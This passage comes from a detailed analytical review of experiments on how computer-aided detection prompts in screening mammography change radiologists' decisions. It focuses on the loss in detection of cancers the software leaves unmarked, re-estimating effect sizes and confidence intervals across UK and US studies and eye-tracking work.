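The published specificities are inconsistent. The overall figures of 86% and 90% are lower than the figures for either kind of normal case, which is impossible for an average. Averaging the figures for the two kinds gives 88% and 93%, and a larger shift. A third estimate, from the correctly marked cancers, is the shift that would lower 90% to 81%. The table compares the estimates, none of which the team calculated.

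| Correction for the difference between groups | Loss on unmarked cancers | Loss on incorrectly marked cancers | Loss on all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 13 | 18 |
| Subtract 9 points | 16 | 4 | 9 |
| Threshold shift from overall specificity | 17 | 5 | 11 |
| Threshold shift from averaged specificity | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Threshold shift from correctly marked cancers | 10 | −3 | 3 |

The minus sign means that readers with CAD recalled slightly more of those cancers than the correction predicts. In every version, the loss on unmarked cancers is at least 10 points. For incorrectly marked cancers, a difference in threshold between the groups could account for the entire loss.

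The cause of that difference matters as much as its size. Alberdi and colleagues conjecture in their handbook chapter that readers with CAD hold back doubtful recalls because the prompts are still to come. If so, CAD itself made the threshold stricter, and the corrected figures are too low, because cancers missed through that added caution are also misses caused by CAD. The two groups had different readers, so nobody can tell whether CAD shifted the threshold or it was stricter to begin with.

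### Six cancers that may have been invisible

If most of the unprompted cancers were not visible on the film, we could learn little about CAD from poor results. The team therefore asked six of the most experienced Study 2 readers, two from each centre, to look at the 30 cancers again and estimate how many readers would recall each woman. The six now knew where each cancer was and could see their own earlier decisions. Their estimates correlated strongly (0.84) with the Study 2 readers' actual decisions, though the six were among those 19 readers.

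For seven of the cancers, at least three judges expected very few or no readers to recall the woman. Some judges considered one of the seven visible but difficult. The team classed the other six as probably occult, meaning that mammography could not show them. CAD left four of the six unmarked and marked two incorrectly. Nearly all were calcifications on films of poor technical quality, and the judges rated the breast tissue as dense.

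Without those six, readers recalled 73% of the remaining 24 cancers without CAD and 61% with it. They recalled 54% and 33% of the unmarked cancers, and 67% and 55% of the incorrectly marked ones. All these differences remained significant. The handbook chapter gives only the figures that exclude the six cancers, which is why different totals are cited for the same experiment. The raw losses are now 21 points for unmarked cancers, 12 for incorrectly marked ones, and about 15 for the 14 cancers in both groups combined. Subtracting the 9 points leaves losses of about 12, 3 and 6 points, respectively.

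So invisible cancers cannot explain the whole difference between the groups. Removing cancers that nobody can see should make the measured loss larger, because those cancers make the two groups look more alike. Oddly, the loss became smaller here. The published percentages imply that unaided readers recalled the women with these six cancers in roughly 45% of readings, and readers with CAD in about 19%.

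Unaided readers recalled far fewer healthy women than that, about 14%. Either some of the six cancers were visible after all, or something else on those poor films looked suspicious. The team scored by case, so we cannot tell which from the results. The smaller set is therefore not clearly better. It removes cancers that a reader may have had no chance of finding, but it may also remove some that unaided readers found and readers with CAD missed.

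### Nine cancers, or five

The paper's significance tests are analyses of variance, which compare the difference between the groups with the variation within them. The published values fit an analysis in which each of the 39 readers contributes one score per class. For example, the test statistic for specificity was 3.91, which was not significant. With one score per reader, it would have needed to exceed about 4.1 to be significant. If the team had treated all 1,170 decisions on normal cases as independent, 3.91 would have been just high enough.

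Counting by reader is sound within limits. Approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published values, are 14 to 36 points for the raw loss on unmarked cancers and 5 to 21 points for the raw loss on incorrectly marked ones. For correctly marked cancers, the interval runs from a 4-point gain to a 22-point loss, so the 9-point correction is based on an imprecise estimate.

These intervals account for variation between readers but not between cancers. If the standard deviation between cancers is again 20 points, the interval for the nine unmarked cancers widens to about 8 to 42. Removing the six doubtful cases leaves only five unmarked cancers, so each counts for a fifth of the result. The team chose these cancers, from films that the manufacturer had used to train the software, because CAD had failed on them. They may therefore be harder than the cancers CAD misses in a clinic.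 Povyakalo and colleagues, who include all four members of the 2004 team, later warned that effects observed in evaluations of CAD may be an artefact of the sample.

### Half the women had cancer

Cancer was about 100 times as common in the test set as in screening, and CAD missed two thirds of the cancers. That high miss rate largely explains why overall sensitivity fell so much (16 points, from 68% to 52%). If CAD lowers sensitivity by 9 points on unprompted cancers and true prompts have no effect, overall sensitivity would fall by 6 points on this set but by less than 3 on the mix of cancers in the earlier trial. The 16-point drop therefore can't be used to predict CAD's effect in a screening programme.

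Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that the high share of cancers might also have changed how people read. They argue that it is unlikely to explain why one group did worse than the other, because both groups saw the same set. This answers the objection if the high share affected both groups equally, but a high share may also change how far readers rely on CAD, which only one group had.

The readers in Study 1 knew ImageChecker from the trial as a sensitive tool, and mammograms without prompts had usually been normal there. In the new set, nine of the 27 mammograms without prompts showed cancer. The team acknowledges that the readers' expectations may have affected how they dealt with the cancers CAD missed, and reports signs that readers adjust to how often they expect CAD to fail. In screening, a mammogram without prompts is almost always normal, so readers there have even more reason to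 be reassured by one. The test set may therefore understate the loss in detection for each unmarked cancer in practice, although it greatly exaggerates how often such cancers occur.

The 2004 paper concludes only that possible automation bias deserves further study because it may harm decisions on some kinds of case. The conference abstract a year later makes a stronger claim, that the results "strongly suggest" incorrect CAD output had biased the readers. Alberdi and colleagues also argue that even if their figures do not carry over to the clinic, the experiment shows ways CAD could do harm that its evaluators had not been looking for. In their 2005 summary, they go further and treat such behaviour, even under partly artificial conditions, as evidence that it is likely to occur in practice.

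## The same readers with and without CAD

The City University team found a raw loss of 25 points over all nine unmarked cancers, and 21 points after excluding four that may have been invisible. But the two groups had different readers, and nobody could tell how much of the loss came from that difference. Having each reader judge the same films with and without CAD removes this doubt. Researchers in the UK and the US ran several such experiments, and the two largest found average omission losses well below 10 points.

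### No average effect in the UK trial

The UK's Health Technology Assessment programme funded the trial of ImageChecker that the City University team later built on. Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, describe two tests at five screening centres. In the first, between January 2001 and July 2002, 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians each read 180 cases twice, once with CAD and once without. The researchers trained all 50 readers to use CAD.

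Screening had found 40 of the 60 cancers in the set. The other 20 were interval cancers, and a panel that reviewed the films judged that the original readers had missed them. CAD made no significant difference to average sensitivity or specificity, and radiologists and radiographers did about equally well.

To give CAD a better chance in their second test, Taylor and colleagues collected 44 cancers that a reader had previously missed, favouring those that CAD prompted, and mixed them with 76 other films. Among 35 readers, sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% with CAD, and specificity from 86% to 87%. Neither rise quite reached statistical significance, and the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a fall of 0.3 percentage points to a gain of 6.4. Because the team favoured prompted cancers, the result provides evidence about the prompting gain but very little about omission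 loss.

### Splitting the trial by what CAD marked

An average effect near zero could mean that readers ignored the prompts, or that they found more of some cancers and fewer of others. To find out, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues sorted the decisions from the first test by what CAD had done with each case (*Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, 2005).

| Wrong decisions | Without CAD | With CAD |
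|---|---|---|
| Correctly prompted cancers (45) | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Unprompted cancers (15) | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| All cancers (60) | 24.7% | 24.2% |
| Normal cases with prompts (99) | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| Normal cases without prompts (21) | 15.5% | 9.7% |

With CAD, the readers' detection rate was 2.3 points lower on the 15 cancers it did not prompt and 1.6 points higher on the 45 it did. Neither difference is statistically significant. The text and the published error rates show that one table of raw counts in the paper has its headings swapped, so the unaided readings are labelled "With CAD".

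Between sessions, readers reversed 162 of roughly 750 decisions on unprompted cancers, or 22%. They did worse with CAD in 89 of these reversals and better in 73, so the measured loss is a net 16 decisions, among many reversals that reflect ordinary inconsistency.

The contrast between the two kinds of cancer is better supported than either figure alone. The team gave each cancer one score for how much CAD had changed the readers' error rate on it, and the scores differed significantly between prompted and unprompted cancers, though only just (p = 0.045). The team grouped the cancers by CAD's output, not by the readers' decisions, so the contrast can't have come from sorting cancers by chance results in the unaided session.

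That analysis can also be used to calculate a confidence interval for the loss. The published test statistic implies that the change in error rate had a standard deviation of about 6 points across cancers, part of which is chance. This is far below the 20 points assumed in earlier examples. With 15 unprompted cancers, it gives a 95% confidence interval from about a 1-point gain to a 6-point loss. The interval would be wider if the effect of CAD varied more among unprompted cancers than among prompted ones, which is quite possible because readers are so consistent on easy cancers.

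So the trial seems to rule out an average omission loss of 10 points for these readers and cancers, but it could have missed a loss that large on unmarked cancers, because each of its three sets had only one or two. Most of its 15 unprompted cancers were incorrectly marked, and the City University figures show little or no loss on that kind once they are corrected for the difference between the groups.

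The last row of the table gives indirect evidence about unmarked cancers. When CAD marked nothing on a normal mammogram, the same readers recalled 9.7% of the women, compared with 15.5% without CAD. This was the only significant difference among the four kinds of case. Fewer recalls benefit healthy women, but a reader who becomes less willing to recall when CAD marks nothing can't limit that change to them, and may also recall fewer women whose cancers CAD missed.

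In the threshold model from the previous section, a fall from 15.5% to 9.7% corresponds to a threshold stricter by 0.28 standard deviations. In the City University set without the doubtful cancers, unaided readers recalled 54% of the unmarked cancers. If readers using CAD applied the stricter threshold to those cancers, they would recall about 43%, a loss of 11 points. This is close to the 12-point loss that remained in that set after the 9-point correction for the difference between the groups. The calculation relies on 21 normal cases and a simple model, but the fall was measured in the same readers with and without CAD.

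The two experiments are therefore easier to reconcile than they appear from their headline figures. If five of the trial's 15 unprompted cancers were unmarked and had a loss of 11 points, and the other ten had no loss, the average loss would be nearly 4 points, which is within the trial's interval.

### Scoring the lesion instead of the woman

All these figures come from scoring by case. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, scored the same readings by lesion, using the paper forms on which the trial's readers had marked what they saw on a diagram of the mammogram. They traced the CAD prompts and the known cancer areas onto transparencies, laid these over the diagrams to see which marks coincided, and entered 2,889 reports on 59 cancers into a database. They excluded one cancer because its paperwork no longer existed.

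The analysis covered the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. An expert radiologist identified 82 areas of cancer on those films. CAD had correctly prompted 48 of these areas, prompted one as the wrong kind of lesion and left 33 without a prompt. For each area, the team recorded whether the reader had marked it and whether the reader had rated it at least 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion, a rating that would normally lead to a recall.

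With CAD, readers marked the 34 unprompted or wrongly prompted areas 4.7 percentage points less often and rated them suspicious 3.7 points less often. Both falls were significant, with lower 95% bounds of 1.9 and 1.2 points respectively. With CAD, readers also marked correctly prompted areas 1.6 points more often and rated them suspicious 2.0 points more often.

These losses are larger than the 2.3 points from scoring by case. Some of the difference is to be expected, because the team left out the 14 cancers that every reader recalled in both sessions, where CAD could have had no visible effect. Scoring by area also avoids crediting a reader who missed the tumour but recalled the case for harmless tissue.

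But a missed area is not always a missed cancer. Most tumours show up in two views, and the 45 cancers had an average of 1.8 areas each. At that rate, 15 unprompted cancers would have only about 27 areas, so some of the 34 unprompted areas probably belonged to tumours that CAD had prompted in the other view. A reader who circles the tumour only in the prompted view does the woman no harm, but the analysis counts the second area as missed.

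The same forms show that readers paid some attention to the prompts. When CAD placed a false prompt on one of these films, readers were 12.3 points more likely to mark the spot with CAD than without it, and 4.9 points more likely to call it suspicious. For true prompts, both increases were only 2.8 points.

### The best readers and the hardest cancers

The most striking figure from the trial is a loss of 14.5 points, and it is also the easiest to misuse. Povyakalo and colleagues wanted to know whether CAD affects good and poor readers differently, and whether the answer depends on the cancer. They gave every cancer a difficulty, defined as the share of the 50 readers who missed it without CAD. A cancer that ten readers missed has a difficulty of 0.2. They gave every reader a score for ability, again from the unaided session:

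ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Someone who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76, with an average of 0.57. Eighteen of the 60 cancers had a difficulty of 0.

The team then fitted two logistic regressions, one to the unaided decisions and one to the aided ones. Each predicts the probability that a reader of ability s recalls a cancer of difficulty d. A stepwise procedure built the equations from powers and products of the two measures, and kept a term only if it improved the fit by more than a fixed penalty for complexity. The estimated effect of CAD is the difference between the two predictions:

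impact(d, s) = p with CAD(d, s) − p without CAD(d, s)

The effect of CAD on the estimated chance of recall varied with d and s. The largest increase was 8.7 points, from 66.3% to 75.0%, for a slightly below-average reader and a fairly easy cancer (difficulty 0.28). The largest decrease was 22.5 points, from 73.5% to 51.0%, for the most able reader in the trial and a cancer that half the readers missed.

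To check the map against the raw decisions, the team split the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5. This gave six "highly discriminating" readers and 44 others, and 15 difficult cancers and 45 easier ones. With CAD, the 44 readers' sensitivity on the easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six readers' sensitivity on the difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7).

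The second result comes from 89 pairs of readings, in which the six readers recalled about 13 fewer women with CAD. With CAD, the other 44 readers recalled about 32 more women with easier cancers. CAD raised the total number of correct decisions on cancers by 17, so the combined change for the 44 readers on difficult cancers and the six on easier ones must have been only about two decisions. The trial therefore gives little sign that the ordinary reader did worse with CAD on difficult cancers.

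The trial's 15 difficult cancers were not the same as the 15 that CAD left unprompted, so the 14.5 points should not be treated as an omission loss. Povyakalo and colleagues report that CAD correctly prompted four of the difficult cancers and missed eight of the easier ones. Those counts imply 41 prompted cancers, but another table in the paper gives 45, so the exact overlap is uncertain.

The team repeated the check on the 15 unprompted cancers alone and found no significant effect of CAD. In separate regressions for prompted and unprompted cancers, the largest fall was 43 points among the correctly prompted cancers, compared with 16 points among the unprompted ones. A missing prompt can't explain misses on prompted cancers, so it accounts for at most part of what happened to the six best readers.

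CAD may also not have affected them at all. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after looking at the map, and put them where the effect seemed to change sign. They say so openly and call the analysis exploratory, but a confidence interval for a group picked this way is too narrow. It is calculated as if the group had been fixed in advance, without allowing for the other places where the lines could have gone.

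Regression to the mean would tend to make the best readers look worse with CAD even if CAD did nothing, because the team measured ability only in the unaided session. A reader's score in one session is partly skill and partly luck. The six highest scorers out of 50 are likely to include some who were lucky in the unaided session, and their luck will not carry over to the session with CAD.

Povyakalo and colleagues reply that they do not believe regression to the mean had a significant influence, because readers' ability scores were not significantly related to their unaided sensitivity (p = 0.08). This is a weak defence, since a p-value of 0.08 with 50 readers suggests a relationship more than it rules one out. Also, on the difficult cancers, which are the ones that matter here, the six had recalled 40% without CAD and the other 44 readers only 29%.

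The trial's figures allow a rough estimate of how much luck was involved. Between sessions, readers reversed 14% of their decisions on cancers and 18% on normal cases. Inconsistency of that size would account for about a third of the variance in the ability scores. Choosing the top six would then inflate their unaided sensitivity on the difficult cancers by roughly 4 to 6 points. Subtracting this leaves most of the 14.5-point difference but puts the lower end of the confidence interval below zero.

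Two findings support a real effect. With CAD, the six readers recalled about 26% of the difficult cancers, a lower share than the other readers recalled unaided, whereas regression to the mean should only have pulled them towards the others. The 2008 analysis by Alberdi and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring ability and difficulty over both sessions together, and still found that the top 10% to 20% of readers did significantly worse with CAD on areas of medium difficulty. However, CAD had correctly prompted those areas too, so the finding may mean that prompts distract good readers, but it isn't evidence of an omission loss.

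### Nineteen radiologists in the US

Taplin, Rutter and Lehman's 2006 experiment included far more cancers that CAD did not mark. Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reports that the researchers selected 341 mammograms from more than 56,000 screening mammograms taken between 1996 and 1998. Of these, 114 came from women who developed breast cancer within a year, 113 from women who developed it between 13 months and two years later, and 114 from women who stayed free of cancer for two years. Nineteen radiologists read the set with and without CAD, six months apart.

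| Cancers diagnosed within a year | Without CAD | With CAD | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled, all cancers | 63.2% | 62.0% | −1.2 |
| Recalled, marked by CAD | 82.7% | 83.1% | +0.4 |
| Recalled, not marked by CAD | 37.4% | 30.1% | −7.3 |

The effect of CAD differed significantly between the marked and unmarked groups. The pattern was similar for the cancers found in the second year. Taplin inferred that the radiologists may have been deferring to the software, and said the results raised the question of whether CAD could do harm.

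"Unmarked" here seems to mean that CAD did not mark the lesion, even if it marked something else on the film. If so, the 7.3-point omission loss covers all unprompted cancers, not only those on mammograms without any prompts.

It is less clear which cancers the two subgroups include. Patient Care Online introduces the comparison as one between visible masses that CAD marked and visible masses that it did not, but then gives the percentages for "marked cancer". If the two groups made up all 114 cancers, the unaided figures would imply about 65 marked and 49 unmarked, and overall sensitivity with CAD should have been about 60%, but it was 62.0%. So either the subgroups leave out some cancers, as they would if they contained only visible masses, or the percentages come from a statistical model rather than simple counts. It is safest to treat 49 as the largest likely number of unprompted cancers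 behind the estimate, and not to apply the 7.3 points to calcifications.

If these radiologists were as inconsistent between sessions as the UK readers, and if there were 49 unprompted cancers, the 95% confidence interval for the 7.3-point loss would run from about 4 to 10 points. With 30 cancers, it would be a few points wider. An omission loss of about 5 points would fit both this experiment and the UK trial, so the difference between 7.3 and 2.3 points doesn't necessarily mean that American radiologists relied more on CAD.

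The radiologists also recalled fewer healthy women when they used CAD. Their specificity rose from 72% to 75%, according to HealthDay's *Doctors Judgment Still Trumps Mammography Advances* (2006). In the threshold model, that is a shift of 0.09 standard deviations, which would lower recall of the unprompted cancers from 37.4% to about 34%. A generally stricter threshold could therefore explain roughly 3 points of the 7.3-point drop.

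Unlike in the City University comparison, the same people read with and without CAD. Unless something else made them stricter in the aided session, CAD caused the shift, and the 3 points from it count toward the loss along with the other 4. The same shift should have lowered their recall of the cancers that CAD did mark by 2 or 3 points. Recall of those cancers held steady, so true prompts probably helped a little more than the 0.4-point gain suggests.

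Readers sometimes recall more women when they use CAD. In the interval-cancer test in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, recalls rose among women with and without cancer. The published percentages imply that the 31 interval cancers included 11 clear false negatives, ten of which CAD prompted, and 20 cancers with only minimal signs, six of which it prompted. Sensitivity for those 20 rose from 22.3% to 30.7% with CAD, even though most of them had no prompt. But recall of women without cancer rose by nearly as much, 7 percentage points.

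A general increase in recalls like this can hide an omission loss. The radiologists may have recalled more of the unprompted cancers than before, but fewer than they would have if something other than CAD had made them equally willing to recall patients. The test gives no separate figure for unprompted cancers, so it can't be used to estimate the loss.

### When researchers control the prompts

In the experiments so far, the software's output determined which cancers went without a prompt. In work first published in 2001, Bin Zheng and colleagues controlled this themselves, varying both the share of lesions that carried a cue (their term for a prompt) and the number of false cues. Povyakalo and colleagues cite the 2001 results as strong support for the view that incorrect output biases readers. *Detection and classification performance levels of mammographic masses* (Zheng, Swensson and colleagues,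 2004) reported a later experiment that concentrated on masses and tested both whether readers found them and how well they classified them.

*Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (Poller, Zheng and colleagues, 2002) gives the clearest numbers for uncued lesions, from a companion experiment with a single radiologist. The 120 mammograms contained 57 masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications. The radiologist read them once without cues and then under four settings, with cues on either 90% or 50% of the lesions and an average of either 0.5 or 2 false cues per image. Half a false cue per image is two per four-view examination, about the rate of ImageChecker.

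The radiologist's unusual task was to ignore every cued spot and report only what looked suspicious elsewhere. The radiologist found 76% of the lesions without cues, but 43% to 60% of the uncued lesions with cues on the screen, depending on the setting. Detection was significantly worse when there were more false cues.

This is a surprisingly large drop for a reader whose only job was to search the uncued areas. It suggests that cues can interfere with the search itself, even when the reader has no reason to be reassured by the lack of a cue. Poller and colleagues conclude that a poor cueing system could lose at least as much in uncued areas as it gains in cued ones.

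One radiologist can't represent all radiologists, though, and the comparison is fair only if the uncued lesions were as easy to find as the rest. The 76% appears to cover all 95 lesions. If the uncued ones were fainter than average, the radiologist would have found fewer of them under any setting. With cues on 90% of the lesions, only about ten were uncued, so each one changed the result by about 10 percentage points.

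### The estimates side by side

The first four rows of the table come from the same readings in the UK trial, so they are not independent evidence. The intervals marked "about" are approximated from published figures using the assumptions given above.

| Experiment and measure | Readers | Unprompted cancers | Loss in points | 95% confidence interval or other measure of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
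| UK trial, woman recalled | 50 | 15 | 2.3 | about −1 to 6 |
| UK trial, cancer area marked | 50 | 34 areas | 4.7 | at least 1.9 |
| UK trial, cancer area judged suspicious | 50 | 34 areas | 3.7 | at least 1.2 |
| UK trial, best readers on difficult cancers | 6 | about 11 of 15 | 14.5 | 3.4 to 25.7, too narrow because the team chose the groups afterwards |
| Taplin and colleagues, woman recalled | 19 | probably 49 at most | 7.3 | about 4 to 10, wider with fewer cancers |
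| Poller and colleagues, lesion found | 1 | about 10 or 48 lesions, depending on the setting | 16 to 33 | significant (p ≤ 0.05), but for one reader only |

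## Why an absent prompt changes a reader's decision

In the two largest experiments that had the same readers work with and without CAD, average omission losses were about 2 and 7 points. Those figures don't show why the losses occurred. With CAD, a reader may search the mammogram less thoroughly, see the tumour but take the missing prompt as a sign that it is harmless, or become less willing to recall anyone. The remedy depends on the cause, because telling readers to search harder won't help a reader who saw the tumour and dismissed it.

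### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can test the explanations by tracking readers' eye movements, having readers mark what they find, and counting how many healthy women the readers recall.

| | Less searching | Reassurance from the missing prompt | Stricter threshold for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | Cover less of the mammogram, especially away from prompts | Much the same | Much the same |
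| Tumour without a prompt | Reader often never finds it | Reader finds it but judges it less suspicious | Reader finds it but recalls less readily |
| Tumour with a correct prompt | Little or no loss | No loss | Fewer recalls |
| Healthy women | Perhaps fewer recalls, because readers notice fewer harmless shadows | Fewer recalls where CAD marks nothing | Fewer recalls with or without prompts |

All three explanations could be true at once, for different readers or for the same reader on different films. Some of their predictions also overlap. For instance, a rise in specificity fits any of them unless the researchers analyze mammograms with and without prompts separately.

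### How a missing prompt counts as evidence

Reassurance sounds like a mistake, but a missing prompt really does make cancer less likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds of cancer after seeing no prompt = odds before × P(no prompt if cancer) / P(no prompt if harmless)

Suppose a reader finds a shadow that she thinks has a 5% chance of being cancer, or odds of 1 to 19, and that CAD prompts 80% of cancers and 40% of harmless shadows that look like this one. CAD would then fail to prompt the shadow 20% of the time if it is cancer and 60% of the time if it is harmless. A missing prompt therefore cuts the odds of cancer to a third, or 1 to 57, and the chance of cancer falls from 5% to 1.7%.

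To show how this affects her results, this example uses 1,000 women with such a shadow and another 1,000 with a fainter one that has a 2% chance of being cancer. The reader recalls a woman if the chance of cancer is at least 3%. All the rates are invented.

| Shadow and CAD output | Women | Cancers | Chance of cancer | Recall without CAD | Recall with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer shadow, prompt | 420 | 40 | 9.5% | Yes | Yes |
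| Clearer shadow, no prompt | 580 | 10 | 1.7% | Yes | No |
| Fainter shadow, prompt | 408 | 16 | 3.9% | No | Yes |
| Fainter shadow, no prompt | 592 | 4 | 0.7% | No | No |

With CAD she recalls 56 women with cancer instead of 50, and 772 healthy women instead of 950. But she misses all 14 unprompted cancers, and she would have recalled ten of them without CAD, so her omission loss is 71 percentage points. She still recalls more women with cancer and fewer healthy women overall, so an omission loss by itself does not prove that a reader is using CAD badly. The loss is this large only because every case here is borderline. In practice, many cancers are obvious enough that a missing prompt would not change the decision.

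The reader can still give the missing prompt too much weight. The calculation assumes that CAD prompts 80% of cancers that look like this one, but by one count it correctly prompted only four of the 15 most difficult cancers in the UK trial. If CAD prompts only half of the cancers among the clearer shadows, 25 of the 595 women without a prompt (4.2%) have cancer, and the reader should recall all 595. If she still trusts the 80% figure, she will recall none of them and miss all 25 cancers.

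A mammogram with no prompts is also evidence against cancer. In the UK trial, 21 of the 120 normal cases (17.5%) had no prompts, compared with three to six of the 60 cancers. On those figures, having no prompts lowered the odds of cancer by roughly 40% to 70%. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* reports a higher share of normal cases without prompts, 306 of 851 (36%). The more often normal mammograms have no prompts, the more reassuring a mammogram without prompts should be, provided the software does not also leave more cancers unmarked.

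Alberdi and colleagues made a similar argument in 2005. Because most mammograms carried prompts, a reader learned more from one without any. They doubted that anyone could follow the instruction to disregard missing prompts, and thought it might be wrong in principle to try. They suggested giving readers a rule of thumb for how much weight a missing prompt deserves, and occasionally slipping made-up cases with wrong CAD output into the normal workload to remind readers of the software's errors.

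### Watching readers at work

There is direct evidence that some readers reason this way. Members of the same team spent about a month in total observing and filming UK readers using CAD, both under trial conditions and in everyday screening. The readers thought aloud as they worked, and the observers later went through the difficult cases with them.

Readers used prompts to help them decide whether to recall a woman, not only to direct their attention. One reader said of a woman with dense breasts, "This is a case where without the prompt I'd probably let it go", and decided she would probably recall the woman. The observers also saw readers treat a missing prompt as evidence against recall.

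Over time, readers came to believe they knew what the software would mark. They often predicted its prompts, and some complained that it had missed obvious features. A reader would presumably give a missing prompt more weight if she thought CAD was good at detecting that kind of feature. This could be sensible if she is right about what CAD detects well, but in daily work she rarely learns which unprompted features turned out to be cancer.

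Alberdi and colleagues do not say how often readers used missing prompts in this way, so their observations show that it happens but not that it accounts for the measured losses. Asking readers to think aloud also favours this explanation over less searching, because readers can explain why they dismissed a shadow but cannot describe one they never looked at. The team found no evidence that CAD reduced attention, but acknowledged that they could not rule it out.

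### What the paper forms can tell

The UK trial's paper forms allow a partial test. In the 2008 analysis by Alberdi and colleagues, readers marked areas of cancer that CAD had not prompted, or had prompted wrongly, 4.7 percentage points less often with CAD than without it. But they rated those areas suspicious (3 or more out of 5) only 3.7 percentage points less often.

If readers had found these areas as often as before but thought them less suspicious, low ratings should have become more common. Instead, marks rated 1 or 2 became about 1 point less common. Readers no longer marked the areas on the forms at all, which at first suggests that they searched less.

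A reader may see a shadow, decide that it is harmless and leave it off the form. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a prompt may sometimes lead a reader to write down a feature she would otherwise have noticed and dismissed. If so, she may have seen a tumour that she left off the form, and the forms cannot show whether the absence of a prompt made her search less or reassured her that what she saw was harmless.

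Readers' ratings of prompted areas are evidence against the idea that CAD made them more reluctant to recall in general. With CAD, readers rated correctly prompted cancers as suspicious slightly more often, and did the same for harmless areas with false prompts. A general reluctance to recall would have lowered both rates. The trial's normal cases also fit this explanation, since recalls fell only where CAD had marked nothing. The lower recall rates across the board in the City University experiment may reflect only a difference between its two groups.

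Alberdi and colleagues concluded that readers had become partly dependent on prompts, but they objected to calling this "complacency". They thought the dependence might be an unavoidable result of a demanding task and software that produces so many false prompts. If so, only redesigning the software would control it.

### Where people look

Eye tracking can show whether a person looked at a target. In *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) used it in two experiments with 47 people who had no training in radiology. The participants searched for the letter T among many Ls, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *CAD May Result in Incomplete Image Observation* (2012).

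Observers searched less of the image when they used CAD. They spent much more time on marked areas and less on the rest, and their gains on marked targets roughly equaled their losses on unmarked ones, as Ridley (2012) reports in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*. Drew and colleagues concluded that CAD can "engender a sense of certainty that can lead to incomplete search", as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation*.

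This is good evidence that marks can reduce searching, but the marks appeared with the image, whereas first-generation CAD instructions required readers to search the image before seeing any marks. An absent mark is also less likely to reassure readers in this task than in mammography, because it is easier to tell a T from an L than a tumour from dense tissue.

Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tested the order that the manufacturers recommended. Their observers, who were also not experts, searched each image first without CAD and then with it. During the first search, they looked at less of the image than people who expected no CAD did. This supports the earlier conjecture that readers relax when they know prompts will follow.

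Radiologists may behave differently, though. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a UK eye-tracking study of CT colonography, a scan of the bowel for growths called polyps. CAD drew radiologists' attention to polyps sooner but also led them to spend more time on the scans. They may not have searched more completely, since the extra time could have gone to the marked spots, but the result is evidence against the idea that experts hurry through an image because software is helping them.

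### Searching first, then seeing the cues

If early prompts distract people, delaying them should help. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with 20 people recruited at the University of Warwick, probably mostly students, judging by their age. None had previously learned to read mammograms. After a short training session, each person judged 1,000 images with the prompts (red boxes) shown from the start, and 1,000 in which they searched and answered without prompts, then answered again after the prompts appeared.

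Kunar made the cancer images by pasting one of four tumours onto a normal mammogram. Each set of 1,000 images included 100 with cancer. The cue surrounded the tumour in 60 of these, was in the wrong place in 20, and was absent from 20. Of the 900 normal images, 225 had a false cue.

Participants missed 29% of cancers when the cues appeared immediately and 21% when they searched before seeing the cues, with no overall increase in false alarms. The improvement came from cancers where the cue was in the wrong place. When the cue was correct, searching first raised the miss rate from 6% to 11%, perhaps because people stuck to their first answer. For cancers with no cue, the difference was not significant.

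Searching first did not clearly help with the equivalent of unmarked cancers, where the City University team had found its largest loss. Even the gain on incorrectly marked cancers may not be entirely real. Participants took about 1.25 seconds to give their first answer and only half a second to give their second, so they probably did not search again. Kunar thinks they more likely trusted that the software had found something they had missed. They did not have to point to the tumour, so anyone who changed their answer because of a cue on harmless tissue got credit for finding a cancer elsewhere.

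Kunar takes the lower miss rate as evidence against the safety-net idea, but she compared two ways of using CAD and had no condition without it. People could relax during the first search, as Du-Crow and colleagues found, and still miss less than people who see misleading cues from the start.

### A mild warning and a strong one

Three later experiments used a similar task to test whether warnings help. Each had 40 untrained volunteers. Half read a message about the benefits of the cues and half read one about their drawbacks.

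The warning in the first experiment, that the cues were likely to cause people to miss a cancer if used incorrectly, made no significant difference to misses or false alarms. In the second experiment, the researchers told one group to ignore the cues because they were often incorrect, and told the other group to use them because they were accurate. Half the images contained a cancer. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the cue was in the wrong place (p = 0.04) and raised fewer false alarms on normal images with a cue (p = 0.03). It did about as well as the other group when the cue was correct.

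The third experiment repeated the strong messages with cancers in only 10% of images. The warned group again raised fewer false alarms, but it did not miss significantly fewer cancers. Warnings did not significantly reduce misses of cancers without any cue in any of the three experiments.

The benefit of the strong warning is therefore narrow, and its size is hard to judge because no group read a neutral message. Part of the difference may come from urging one group to rely on the cues. Even people who were told to ignore the cues still did better when a cue was correct than when it was wrong, which suggests that bright marks attract the eye whether or not people want to use them.

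That part of the result could well apply to radiologists, since Kunar's approach assumes that experts and novices share the same basic mechanisms of visual search. The volunteers' results are weaker evidence of how radiologists judge what they find. The volunteers knew which few tumours to look for and usually answered within a couple of seconds, whereas a radiologist has to decide whether an unfamiliar shadow is cancer. Radiologists have also had years to learn that most prompts are false. Although cancer was rarer than in most test sets, at 10% it was still about 20 times as common as in screening.

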